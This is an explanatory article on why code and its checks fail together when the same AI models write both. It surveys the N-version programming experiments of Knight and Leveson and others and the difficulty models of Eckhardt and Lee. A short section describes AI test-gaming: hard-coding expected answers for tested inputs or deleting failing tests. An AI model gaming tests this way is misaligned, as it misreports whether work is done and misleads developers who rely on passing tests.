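# Correlated failures when the same AI models write code and its checks

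## What does it mean for code and its check to fail together?

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its results with the correct ones. Developers also check programs by reading each other's code, comparing a new program with an older one that does the same job, and, for a few critical systems, writing mathematical proofs. Until recently, people wrote nearly all programs and their checks. AI models now write a large part of both, and often the same model writes a piece of code and then its tests.

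A check matters most on the inputs where the code is wrong. If the code and the check reflect the same misunderstanding of the task, the check passes on those inputs and gives the developer a reason to trust a wrong program. Engineers studied this problem among human programmers in the 1980s, when they tried to build highly reliable systems by combining several programs written by separate authors. Much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

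### The forgotten century rule

A function (a small named piece of a program) might receive a year and return whether it is a leap year. Its specification, the statement of what the program should do, is the Gregorian calendar rule that a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. If the author forgets the exception, the function will compute only whether the year is divisible by 4.

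The missing exception is a fault, a mistake in the text of the program. A failure is an event in which the program runs on a particular input and gives a wrong result or no result. A program can contain a fault for a long time without failing. This function gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, and in a 400-year cycle of the calendar it fails on only three inputs, such as 1700, 1800 and 1900.

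A test pairs an input with an expected answer and passes if the program's answer matches. The source of the expected answer is called the oracle. When someone writes a test by hand, the oracle is that person's understanding of what the program should do. The oracle can also be another program, called a reference implementation, whose outputs developers take as correct. They can then generate millions of inputs and compare the two programs' outputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) did this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They wrote a reference program in Python, tried it on 82 small tests, and counted any other program as failing on an input if even one of its 241 output bits differed from the reference program's. A reviewer, human or AI, instead reads the code and judges whether it meets the specification, often without running it.

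Now the author of the leap-year function writes a test, and picks 1900. That is a good choice of input. But the author believes that every fourth year is a leap year, and enters "leap year" as the expected answer. Four things can happen when a test for 1900 meets a function:

| The function's answer for 1900 | The answer the test expects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| not a leap year (right) | not a leap year (right) | The test passes, and the code is right |
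| leap year (wrong) | not a leap year (right) | The test fails, and the author finds the fault |
| not a leap year (right) | leap year (wrong) | The test fails on correct code |
| leap year (wrong) | leap year (wrong) | The test passes, and the fault stays |

The example's author is in the bottom row. The row above it shows how a wrong test can be worse than no test. If a colleague notices the missing exception and repairs the function, the test starts to fail, and someone who trusts the test may undo the repair.

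Tests can also miss the same fault by leaving out century years. The author might write tests for 1996, 2023 and 2024, with the right expected answer each time. All of them pass, with or without the fault. Every finite set of tests leaves most inputs untried, and these gaps matter when they include inputs the code gets wrong. An author who has forgotten that century years are special has no reason to test one. A blind spot is a class of faults that a given author of checks tends to miss, and here the author's blind spot includes the fault in the code.

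### Several versions and a vote

Hardware engineers typically guard against broken parts by running several copies of a component and taking the majority output. This doesn't work for software faults, because every copy contains the same ones. In the late 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming instead, in which several teams, working in isolation from one another, each write a program to the same specification. The programs, called versions, all run on every input, and the system acts on the majority answer. Engineers have used the method for railway switching and for flight-control computations on airliners. It stayed a specialist technique, largely because of cost. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* points out that N versions cost about N times as much as one.

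If three leap-year functions decide by majority vote and one lacks the century exception, the vote still gives the right answer for 1900, so the fault does no harm. If two lack the exception, the vote gives the wrong answer. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. With three versions, a majority vote cannot correct a coincident failure if the wrong answers agree.

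The case for voting depends on how often failures coincide. Failures are independent when one version's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that another version fails on it. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. If all three fail on the same inputs, the vote fails on one input in a thousand, as often as a single version would. Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than independence predicts. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found correlated failures in a well-known 1986 experiment with student programmers.

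Code and its check form the same arrangement with two members. A reference implementation is a second version of the code. A set of tests is a partial version that gives expected outputs for only a few inputs. For any other input it gives no result, which counts as a failure under the definition above. A reviewer produces a verdict rather than outputs, but approving code that fails is the same kind of failure.

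Code and its check cannot outvote each other, so when they disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong. Developers merge the code when the two agree, even though both may be wrong in the same way. A function that returns yes or no has only one possible wrong answer for each input, so two versions that fail on the same input always agree. Programs with richer outputs can be wrong in different ways. Two versions with 241 output bits can both fail on an input and still differ, in which case comparing them reveals an error even though neither is right.

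Researchers often grade a set of tests by its fault detection rate, the share of faulty programs that it exposes. That rate depends on who wrote the faulty programs. Tests that expose 90% of other people's faulty programs may expose far fewer of their own author's, if the 10% they miss come from misunderstandings that the author shares. The tests would still catch the author's typing mistakes, but not the faults caused by those misunderstandings.

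Cost is largely no longer an objection to N-version programming. Ron and colleagues generated 69 candidate programs by running AI models on one specification, whereas the earlier experimenters had to recruit people. The post on Shape of Code suggests that AI-written code might not have to become as reliable as the output of a compiler (the software that turns program text into machine instructions) if vendors could make sure that their models' mistakes were uncorrelated, but it is far from certain that they could.

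### How one mistake gets into both

Keeping two authors apart prevents one from copying the other, but it does not guarantee that their failures are independent, because both may have received the same information or already held the same beliefs. A mistake can reach both the code and its check by at least four routes.

Code and its check can fail together when both follow the same flawed specification. If the specification says only that leap years come every four years, a careful programmer and a careful tester will both get 1900 wrong. Ambiguity often has the same effect, though less reliably, because readers with similar habits tend to settle on the same reading. The Shape of Code post says that people often cite the shared specification as a cause of common mistakes, but its author knew of no published study of it. Ron and colleagues come closer to one, since they traced most of the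 faults in their AI-written programs to weak places in the specification. But all their programs followed the same document, so their experiment cannot show how many coincident failures a second, separately written specification would have removed.

Training data can also cause code and its check to fail together. AI models learn to program from existing code and text, and different models learn from some of the same material. If many of the leap-year functions in that material lack the century exception, two models from rival companies can both reproduce the omission. In their comparison of the two experiments, Ron and colleagues list a common university curriculum as a possible source of correlation among the students of 1986, and common training data as its counterpart among AI models.

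The overlap is complete when the same model writes both the code and the check. Starting a fresh session clears the model's record of writing the code, but its tendencies stay the same, so it is likely to misread the same sentence of the specification again. Closely related models overlap less. Five of the 23 models in the experiment by Ron and colleagues were Anthropic's Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and Ron and colleagues name overlapping lineages of this kind as a further source of shared mistakes. Developers do not always know whether the same model, or a related one, wrote both the code and the check. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, launched a system in October 2026 called Copilot Fusion, which selects the model or mix of models for each step of a coding task.

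The last route arises when whoever writes the check can see the code, even if someone else wrote it. A tester who has just read the one-line leap-year function may take the expected answer for 1900 from the function instead of the calendar. Running the function on 1900 and pasting the output into the test has the same result. Such a test cannot fail on the code as it stands. It is still useful for detecting whether a later edit changes the program's behaviour, but it can't show whether that behaviour was right to begin with. Errors can also pass from the tests to the code. If the tests are written first and the programmer adjusts the code until they pass, a wrong expected answer ends up in the code.

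AI models now write code mostly as part of coding agents, which combine a model with software, called the harness, that lets it edit files and run programs. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model chooses an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the two repeat this until the model considers the task complete. Code, tests and test results all pass through the same working session, so a mistake in the code can carry over into its tests. Agents also respond much more to failing tests than to passing ones. The paper cites a benchmark by Shang and co-workers in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked what the updated program should do. If a test wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year and the code has the same fault, the test passes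 and doesn't alert the agent to the error.

### Honest mistakes and gamed tests

A passing test can also hide a fault when an AI model deliberately satisfies the test without doing the task. For example, the model may write a function that returns the expected answers for the tested years and nonsense for all others, or it may delete a test that fails. This is test-gaming, and it is outside the subject here. The expected answers in a gamed test may be correct, whereas in an honest shared mistake the model tries to write a correct function and a correct test but makes the same error in both.

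Gaming the tests and sharing a misunderstanding with them require different remedies. Hiding the tests from the model that writes the code makes gaming much harder, but it does little against a shared misunderstanding. If the author of a hidden test also forgot the leap-year rule for centuries, the test will still have the wrong answer for 1900. One borderline case is a model that rewrites a failing test because it sincerely but wrongly believes the test is at fault. This counts as an honest mistake.

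### How much of the code, and of the testing, AI now does

No one has measured the share of all new code that AI writes, but several partial figures from 2026 suggest it is large. On GitHub, developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before the changes join the project. More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* puts the share of committed code at 65% and adds that 76% of developers cannot verify it fast enough. Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it has a commercial interest in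 the second figure.

More often than not, code changes come with test changes. Milanese and colleagues examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026. Test code changed in 60.1% of the requests with detectable involvement of a coding agent and in 59.4% of the others. These overall rates hide a difference, because agents are more common in some projects than in others. Within the same project, and for changes of equal size, the odds that a request changed test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part. Requests involving agents also added new tests more often, and modified or deleted existing ones less often. Leaving existing tests in place helps independence slightly, because other authors wrote those tests. The data don't show whether a developer or an agent wrote a particular test, since both may work on the same request and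 the record seldom shows how they divided the work.

*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) used a narrower sample that leaves less doubt about authorship. It analysed 4,882 pull requests produced by five coding agents and found test changes in 49.6% of those that altered code under test. It also measured coverage, the share of changed lines that the tests run. Coverage is a weak standard because even the wrong test for 1900 runs the whole one-line leap-year function and so achieves 100%. Even by this standard, the projects' older tests gave little protection, running 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python requests they ran none of the changed lines, so any test that did run them had to come in the same request as the code.

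## Did programs written separately by people fail separately?

When Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming, they expected teams working separately to leave different faults in their programs, so that two versions would seldom fail on the same input. Avizienis later called this the method's "fundamental conjecture", in a passage that Knight and Leveson quote in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). He wrote only that similar errors would have a "low probability", which no experiment can refute because he never said how low. Some engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems made the stronger, testable assumption that the versions' failures were independent.

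Several proposals depended on the conjecture. Avizienis suggested that combining versions nobody had thoroughly tested might both cut costs and raise reliability. Others proposed testing critical programs by writing them twice, running both versions on huge numbers of inputs, and accepting the output as correct wherever the two agreed. Engineers had already put pairs of programs into service. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. Such a system is not safe if both programs are wrong in the same way, because their outputs still agree. Two early experiments on N-version programming would also have missed shared mistakes, because the experimenters took agreement between two versions as proof that both were right.

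### The launch interceptor experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to students in senior and graduate classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and asked each student to write the program in Pascal. The Virginia students wrote nine versions and the Irvine students wrote eighteen, ranging from 327 to 1,004 lines.

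The task came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 points in a plane, representing radar echoes, and must decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. It first evaluates fifteen "launch interceptor conditions", such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. A matrix in the input specifies whether to join each pair of conditions with "and", with "or" or not at all, and the launch decision follows from the results. The program outputs a 15-by-15 matrix of yes-or-no values, a list of fifteen more, and the decision, for a total of 241 bits. Knight and Leveson counted a crash or a single wrong bit as a failure. Ron and colleagues later reused the problem for their AI-written programs.

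The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. They sent questions by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, the answer went to everyone. They could use any reference books, since separate companies might also consult the same books. Each student received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Knight and Leveson generated a different 200 for each program, because a common test might have removed the same faults from all of them.

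Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs. They checked the outputs against a 28th program, which they called the gold program. It came from an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, where it had run on several million inputs. They accepted that all 28 programs might share an undetected fault, but thought it very unlikely. Each random input represented an unusual radar event. If such events came every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about twenty years of use.

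### Results on a million inputs

The programs were good, and most were more reliable than their authors had estimated. Six versions never failed. Twenty-three of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1%. Even so, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
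| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some versions would fail on the same input even if failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how often to expect this. They estimated each version's probability of failure, *p*, from the share of inputs on which it failed. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on an input is the product of the 27 values of 1 − *p*. The probability that exactly one fails is the sum, over the 27 versions, of the probability that that version fails and the other 26 do not. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 leaves *P*, the probability that two or more fail. The observed failure rates give a *P* of about 0.000126, or about 126 inputs in a million, but the actual number was ten times as high.

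Chance alone could push the count somewhat above 126, so they also needed a measure of how surprising 1,255 was. With *n* inputs and *K* coincident failures, they computed

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)).

The numerator is the excess over the expected count, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation, which is about 11 here. If failures were independent, *z* would exceed 2.33 only one time in a hundred, but it was 100.51. Knight and Leveson rejected independence because it was the only doubtful assumption in the calculation.

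The value of *z* grows with the number of inputs, so a *z* of 100 does not mean that the correlation was enormous. The same failure pattern on 10,000 inputs would have given a *z* of about 10. The tenfold excess is a better guide to the size of the effect, but it doesn't show how often many versions failed at once. Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the million inputs, when fewer than one such input would be expected if failures were independent.

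The correlation varied widely between pairs of versions. Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written in Irvine, failed on every one of them. If the two had failed independently, less than one shared failure would be expected. Versions 6 and 22 also came from different universities and failed much more often, but they shared only 15 failures, close to the 11 expected if they had failed independently. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so courses at a single university cannot explain these faults.

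### What the shared faults were

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 versions, and about half of them were shared by two or more versions. Some of the unshared faults were simple slips. One programmer passed the coordinate `y[i]` to a function instead of `y[j]`, which caused that version to fail on 1,297 inputs. The shared faults were generally more obscure.

Four programmers made the same mistake when comparing angles. The specification required them to use a supplied function that treated two numbers as equal if they agreed to a limited precision, but they applied it to the cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but near 0 and 180 degrees the cosine barely changes as the angle changes, so the function can treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each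 of the four versions, but it made more than one version fail on only eight inputs.

Another shared fault was a forgotten case, like the century rule for leap years. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one point between the directions to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with both other points on the same side, or 180 degrees, with the first point in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This omission made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on only 37 of those, because the rest of their calculations differed. A majority vote that included both versions would have gone wrong on those 37 inputs, whereas the cosine fault hardly mattered to a vote, even though it was in four versions.

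Failures also coincided when the faults were different. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson examined the faults more closely in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990). They reported that some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made apparently unrelated errors that still produced correlated failures. Certain special inputs were difficult for several parts of the program at once, so one programmer could mishandle such an input in one part and a second programmer in another. Finding no common fault in the text of two programs therefore doesn't show that they will fail independently. Brilliant and colleagues doubted that small changes in how people developed the programs would remove many of these faults.

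Knight and Leveson attributed the cosine fault to a poor understanding of computer arithmetic, and the missing 180-degree case to a poor understanding of geometry. They thought none of the common faults came from an ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete requirement. The Research Triangle Institute had run into ambiguities when it used an earlier version of the specification, and Knight and Leveson removed them before giving it to the students.

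The experiment was unusual in this respect. Bishop (1995) noted in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that the early experiments generally had many similar faults, caused mainly by the specification. In one of them, three teams each wrote a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but 10 of those 12 were among the 18 faults that remained after acceptance testing. With a poor specification, Knight and Leveson might therefore have observed even more coincident failures.

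### The dispute with Avizienis and his colleagues

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment repeatedly over the next few years. They mainly objected that it had not tested N-version programming, which by then they used to mean a disciplined process with rules for keeping teams apart, communicating with them and testing their work. They attributed the correlated failures to casual methods and classroom programmers, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

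In their reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had followed the definition in Avizienis's own earlier papers, which was to write N versions independently. They added that nobody had run a controlled experiment on whether a different process would reduce correlated failures. The programs were also hard to dismiss as poor work, since a version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while the versions in one of Kelly's experiments had failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs on purpose, which would make the comparison unfair.

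The critics' best evidence came from a study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which Avizienis, Lyu and a colleague had six teams write a flight-control program in six languages. Before acceptance they removed 82 faults, including only one identical pair. Later testing exposed five more, again including one identical pair. Avizienis and Lyu said these results contradicted the 1986 experiment. But they had counted identical faults, while the success of a vote among the programs depends on whether their failures coincide. They published no failure rates and did not test for independence. Their figures also fit what happened to the reactor programs, since identical faults made up a much larger share of those found after acceptance than of those removed before it.

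The two sides also disagreed about whether a longer specification gives programmers more room to differ. Avizienis and Lyu considered the launch interceptor problem too small to allow much variation, because its specification ran to 6 pages and theirs to 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the 64-page specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. It also required the programs to compare intermediate results at fixed points. They thought this made the UCLA versions so similar that comparing them was bound to reveal few identical faults. Knight and Leveson's own specification stated only what the program should do. Their argument is plausible, but neither side could measure how different two programs are, as Knight and Leveson admitted.

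Joseph and others thought 200 inputs were far too few for an acceptance test of critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 inputs were only meant to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. They agreed that life-critical software would need more testing, but doubted that this would remove the shared faults. They cited a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing of eight versions was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They also suggested, reasonably but with little data in 1990, that the people who construct test data are probably prone to the same errors as the programmers.

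Joseph also argued that an N-version system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors. If two of three versions fail with different outputs, there is no majority, and the system can report that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson objected that a system with no output has also failed, since otherwise a program that always stopped would count as perfectly reliable. Joseph's point holds for railway signals, which can safely turn red, but not for an aircraft that must keep flying. It made no difference in this case, as the results were identical when Knight and Leveson's group took the vote separately on each output, as the critics had suggested.

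The use of students was a limitation, as Knight and Leveson agreed. The UCLA study shared it, although Avizienis stressed that his students had worked in pairs, for pay, over a summer. Experience did not obviously protect against shared mistakes. The failures of one Irvine participant, who had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, correlated with those of a Virginia student who had no professional experience.

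Bishop pointed out that the problem being solved may also cause correlated failures. An "or" of several conditions is true if any of them is true, so an error in computing one condition can affect the output only when all the others are false. Whether they are false depends on the input, which is the same for all versions, so two programs with unrelated internal errors will tend to fail on the same inputs. The launch interceptor problem contains many such "or" operations. Bishop estimated that this masking of errors could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, and thought the launch interceptor problem might be close to a worst case.

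### The NASA experiment and a later repetition

NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a larger experiment on a different problem. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied twenty versions of a program, written by sixty programmers from four universities. The program had to work out a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which might have failed. Kelly took part, and according to Knight and Leveson, the development method was close to the one used at UCLA. The versions ran on about 920,000 inputs, and their failures were again not independent.

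This result counters two of the objections, because correlated failures appeared under a more disciplined process and in a program that, according to Bishop, offers little scope for masking. Bishop reported many nearly identical faults, which arose largely because programmers had misunderstood the specification or the problem. He also described two different faults in the part of the program that identifies broken sensors. Both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so the affected versions failed together in bursts. Brilliant and colleagues had found the same pattern in the launch interceptor programs, where different faults caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

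The NASA programmers had worked from an early specification that contained faults. In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote the same program from a corrected version, and each program had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. Cai, Lyu and Vouk then ran all 34 programs on 100,000 random inputs (*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, 2005). Thirty never failed. The other four produced 57 coincident failures. Each involved two programs, one of which was always the same poorly written one.

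Those 57 coincident failures are no more than chance would produce. The failure rates of the four faulty versions predict about 63 under independence, so the test that Knight and Leveson used would not have rejected independence. Individual pairs still departed from it, but in opposite directions. One pair failed together on 25 inputs, where chance predicts about 8, while another pair never failed together, where chance predicts about 17. Cai and colleagues credited the stable specification, better training and a tighter procedure. Any of these may have helped, as may the longer acceptance test, but four faulty programs are too few to tell. The experiment does show that separately written programs don't always have more coincident failures than chance predicts.

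### How much did voting still help?

Knight and Leveson's results show a large benefit from N-version programming, and they never concluded that it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged the data over single versions and over all groups of three. A single version failed on about 0.0007 of inputs, and a majority vote of three failed on about 0.00004, which is 19 times less often. If the 27 versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.000001 of inputs, more than 600 times less often than a single version. So voting removed most failures, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the remaining failure rate more than thirtyfold.

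The same data can be used to estimate how well two programs would check each other, which is closer to the case of checking code against a reference implementation. When one version failed on an input, another version chosen at random also failed on it about 1.8% of the time, compared with about 0.05% if failures were independent. Comparing the two programs would therefore have exposed at least 98% of the failures, and possibly more, since two wrong outputs may still differ. This average depends heavily on the worst version, which produced half of all the failures and shared few of them. The figure could be far lower for some pairs. For example, version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed.

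Estimates of the benefit in the NASA experiment differ widely. Knight and Leveson's reply gives average failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, an improvement by a factor of 30. Bishop put the factor at only 4, and Cai and colleagues put it at 80 to 330, though they started from a single-version failure rate more than ten times the reply's. Part of the disagreement probably comes from averaging over different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues separated the inputs by how many sensors had failed earlier and whether another failed during the run. Voting reduced failures by a factor of about 2 in one of these six situations and 64 in another.

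Cai and colleagues estimated an improvement of 900 to 20,000 times for their own programs, which is too high for a majority vote. In one step they divided the 57 coincident failures by the number of possible groups of three, but did not account for each failing pair belonging to 32 of those groups. With that correction, their counts give an improvement of about 460 times.

A developer could also spend the money for extra versions on making a single program better. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) accepted that failures are correlated but still argued for several versions, especially where failures are expensive. As Littlewood and colleagues describe his argument, it compares how much less often three ordinary versions fail than one with how much less often a state-of-the-art program fails than an ordinary one. If voting makes failures 19 times rarer, a single program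 has to be 19 times as reliable as an ordinary one to match it. Hatton judged that the best development methods of the time improved reliability less than voting could. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as developers aimed for higher reliability.

Littlewood and colleagues doubted that last step. To imitate a worse development process, they removed the best programs from Knight and Leveson's collection one at a time, and the benefit of voting fell from a factor of about 15 to about 8 before rising again. When they removed the worst programs instead, the benefit first dropped from 19 to 7 and later rose as high as 92, although by then few failures remained to count. On the whole, these results support Hatton. The NASA data suggest the opposite, since voting helped least in the situation where single versions were most reliable and most in a situation where they failed often.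 Littlewood and colleagues concluded that developers could not tell in advance which trend their own project would follow.

Others preferred a single version. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, cited a 2001 article by Lui Sha, who compared spending a limited development budget on one reliable program with spending it on several versions, and almost always favoured the single program. Pike added that N-version programming does improve reliability, but too little to justify its cost compared with other kinds of protection. Much of this disagreement was about the cost of extra versions. Making versions cheaper does not make their failures less correlated, and Hatton's argument still depends on voting to remove enough of those failures.

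## Why do separate authors make the same mistakes, and what does a passed check then prove?

The students in the launch interceptor experiment worked separately but still tended to fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson first presented that result in July 1985, six months after *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had explained it mathematically. The paper showed that if some inputs are harder to get right than others, programs written in complete isolation will on average fail together more often than if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies to a program and its check, and it can be used to estimate how much a passed check should raise a developer's confidence.

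### Some inputs are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who could each write a program to the same specification. The difficulty of an input is the share of them whose programs would fail on it. If one programmer in ten forgets the century rule for leap years, the difficulty of the year 1900 is 0.1, while that of 2023, which hardly anyone gets wrong, is close to 0. Commissioning a new version is like picking one programmer from this population at random.

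Suppose a developer picks two programmers, and neither influences the other. On an input of difficulty θ, each version fails with probability θ, so both fail with probability θ². For any one known input, then, the failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input the programs will meet. The chance that both fail in use is the average of θ² over all inputs, counting each input as often as it occurs. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, which measures how widely the quantity spreads around that average. This gives

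P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The mean difficulty is the failure rate of an average version, so the first term is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult.

For example, suppose 1% of inputs have a difficulty of 0.1 and the rest have a difficulty of 0. An average version then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million. But both versions fail on one in a hundred of the difficult inputs, so they fail together on one input in ten thousand overall, which is 100 times as often. When the first version fails, the input must be a difficult one, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 0.001 to 0.1. If every input had a difficulty of 0.001, the versions would be just as reliable on average,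 but their failures would be independent.

Two programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers made different mistakes, because an input's difficulty depends on how many programs fail on it, for whatever reason. This fits the finding that unrelated faults in the launch interceptor programs caused failures on the same inputs. An ambiguous sentence in the specification also raises the difficulty of all the inputs it governs. Keeping the programmers apart changes none of this and can do harm. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 airliner because isolation would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

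Even very reliable programs have this problem. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which no version fails on 98.98% of inputs, and no more than 10% of versions fail on any other input. An average version fails on about two inputs in ten thousand. A majority vote among five versions fails about a hundred times less often, but it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often if the versions failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions; with independent failures, five would be enough.

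When more than half of programs fail on an input, voting makes failure more likely. If 60% fail, at least two of three randomly chosen programs will fail about 65% of the time, and the chance that a majority fails approaches 100% as more programs vote. The same applies when a single AI model writes the same program many times. If the model misreads a sentence of the specification more than half the time, a vote among its programs will usually confirm the misreading.

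These results are averages over all the pairs of programs that might have been written. Eckhardt and Lee pointed out that two particular versions can fail on entirely different inputs. Conversely, in the launch interceptor data, some groups of three versions were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Littlewood and colleagues added that a developer could not expect to measure the difficulty of an input, because that would take many separately written programs. AI models have made it easy to produce that many, but programs sampled from one model measure difficulty only for that model.

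### Two different ways of writing the program

If all programmers find the same inputs difficult, a developer might try having the versions written in different ways. Airbus did this for the flight-control software of its A320. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the mathematics to this case. An input can now have one difficulty for programs written by method A and another for programs written by method B, and the formula becomes

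P(both fail) = (mean difficulty under A) × (mean difficulty under B) + covariance.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are harder than average under one method also tend to be harder than average under the other. It is negative if those inputs tend to be easier than average under the other method, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if they failed independently.

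That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the difficult 1% of inputs from the earlier example is split into two equal groups. Programs written by method A fail with probability 0.15 on the first group and 0.05 on the second, and programs written by method B have the opposite pattern. Programs from either method still fail on one input in a thousand overall. Two A programs fail together on 125 inputs in a million, and an A program and a B program on 75. If failures were independent, either pair would fail together on only one. The covariance between the methods is positive despite their opposite weaknesses, because both kinds of program fail only within the same 1% of inputs. It would be negative only if B programs failed on fewer than one in a thousand of the inputs where A programs fail.

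Bishop described one way that two faulty programs can avoid failing together. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had each written a program to protect a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up experiment, researchers switched on individual faults and measured how often pairs of them caused failures together. Some pairs did so far more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. The pairs with strongly negative correlations were faults in similar functions with a yes-or-no output, where one program's wrong answers were always 1 and the other's were always 0. Only one of those answers can be wrong for a given input, so the two programs never failed together. Similarly, a leap-year function that only makes the mistake of adding leap years cannot fail on the same year as one that only makes the mistake of omitting them.

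Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of real programs. It was positive in the launch interceptor data and negative in data from an experiment with planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues called the negative case rather contrived, and noted that finding it had required 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

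Different methods are still worth having when the covariance is positive. Because (θ<sub>A</sub> − θ<sub>B</sub>)² cannot be negative, the probability that an A program and a B program fail together is no higher than the average of the probabilities for two A programs and for two B programs. But if method B is much less reliable than method A, two A programs can be the better pair. Littlewood and colleagues report a similar proof for larger groups of versions that fail only if every version fails. Other things being equal, the best design uses all the available methods and spreads them as evenly as possible. This rule does not always hold for majority votes, and they warned that in a vote among three versions, using three methods can be worse than using one.

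### From difficult inputs to faults that are hard to find

Code and its check are a pair, but a reviewer or a small set of tests gives no output for most inputs, so it is more natural to ask which faults the check finds. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, adapted the mathematics by replacing inputs with faults. Each possible fault has some probability of escaping a given kind of check, which replaces difficulty in the model. The average weights each fault by how likely it is to be in the program.

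If two people separately apply the same kind of check, the chance that both miss a fault is the average miss rate squared, plus the variance of the miss rate across faults. A second round therefore finds fewer faults than it would if the misses were independent, because the faults that survive the first round are harder than average to find. If the two checks are of different kinds, the covariance between their miss rates replaces the variance.

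Littlewood and colleagues applied this to an experiment on railway signalling. The experimenters trained computer science students either to check code by reading it or to test programs by running them. Each student then examined two simulated signalling programs, each with eight planted faults that real engineers had made. After exclusions there were 27 code checkers and 36 testers. From the share of students who missed each fault, one can calculate what two rounds would miss:

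| Program and checks | Faults that both rounds miss | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1, two code checks | 23.5% | 17.0% |
| Program 1, two tests | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Program 1, one of each | 19.9% | 19.4% |
| Program 2, two code checks | 25.3% | 19.3% |
| Program 2, two tests | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| Program 2, one of each | 17.9% | 21.7% |

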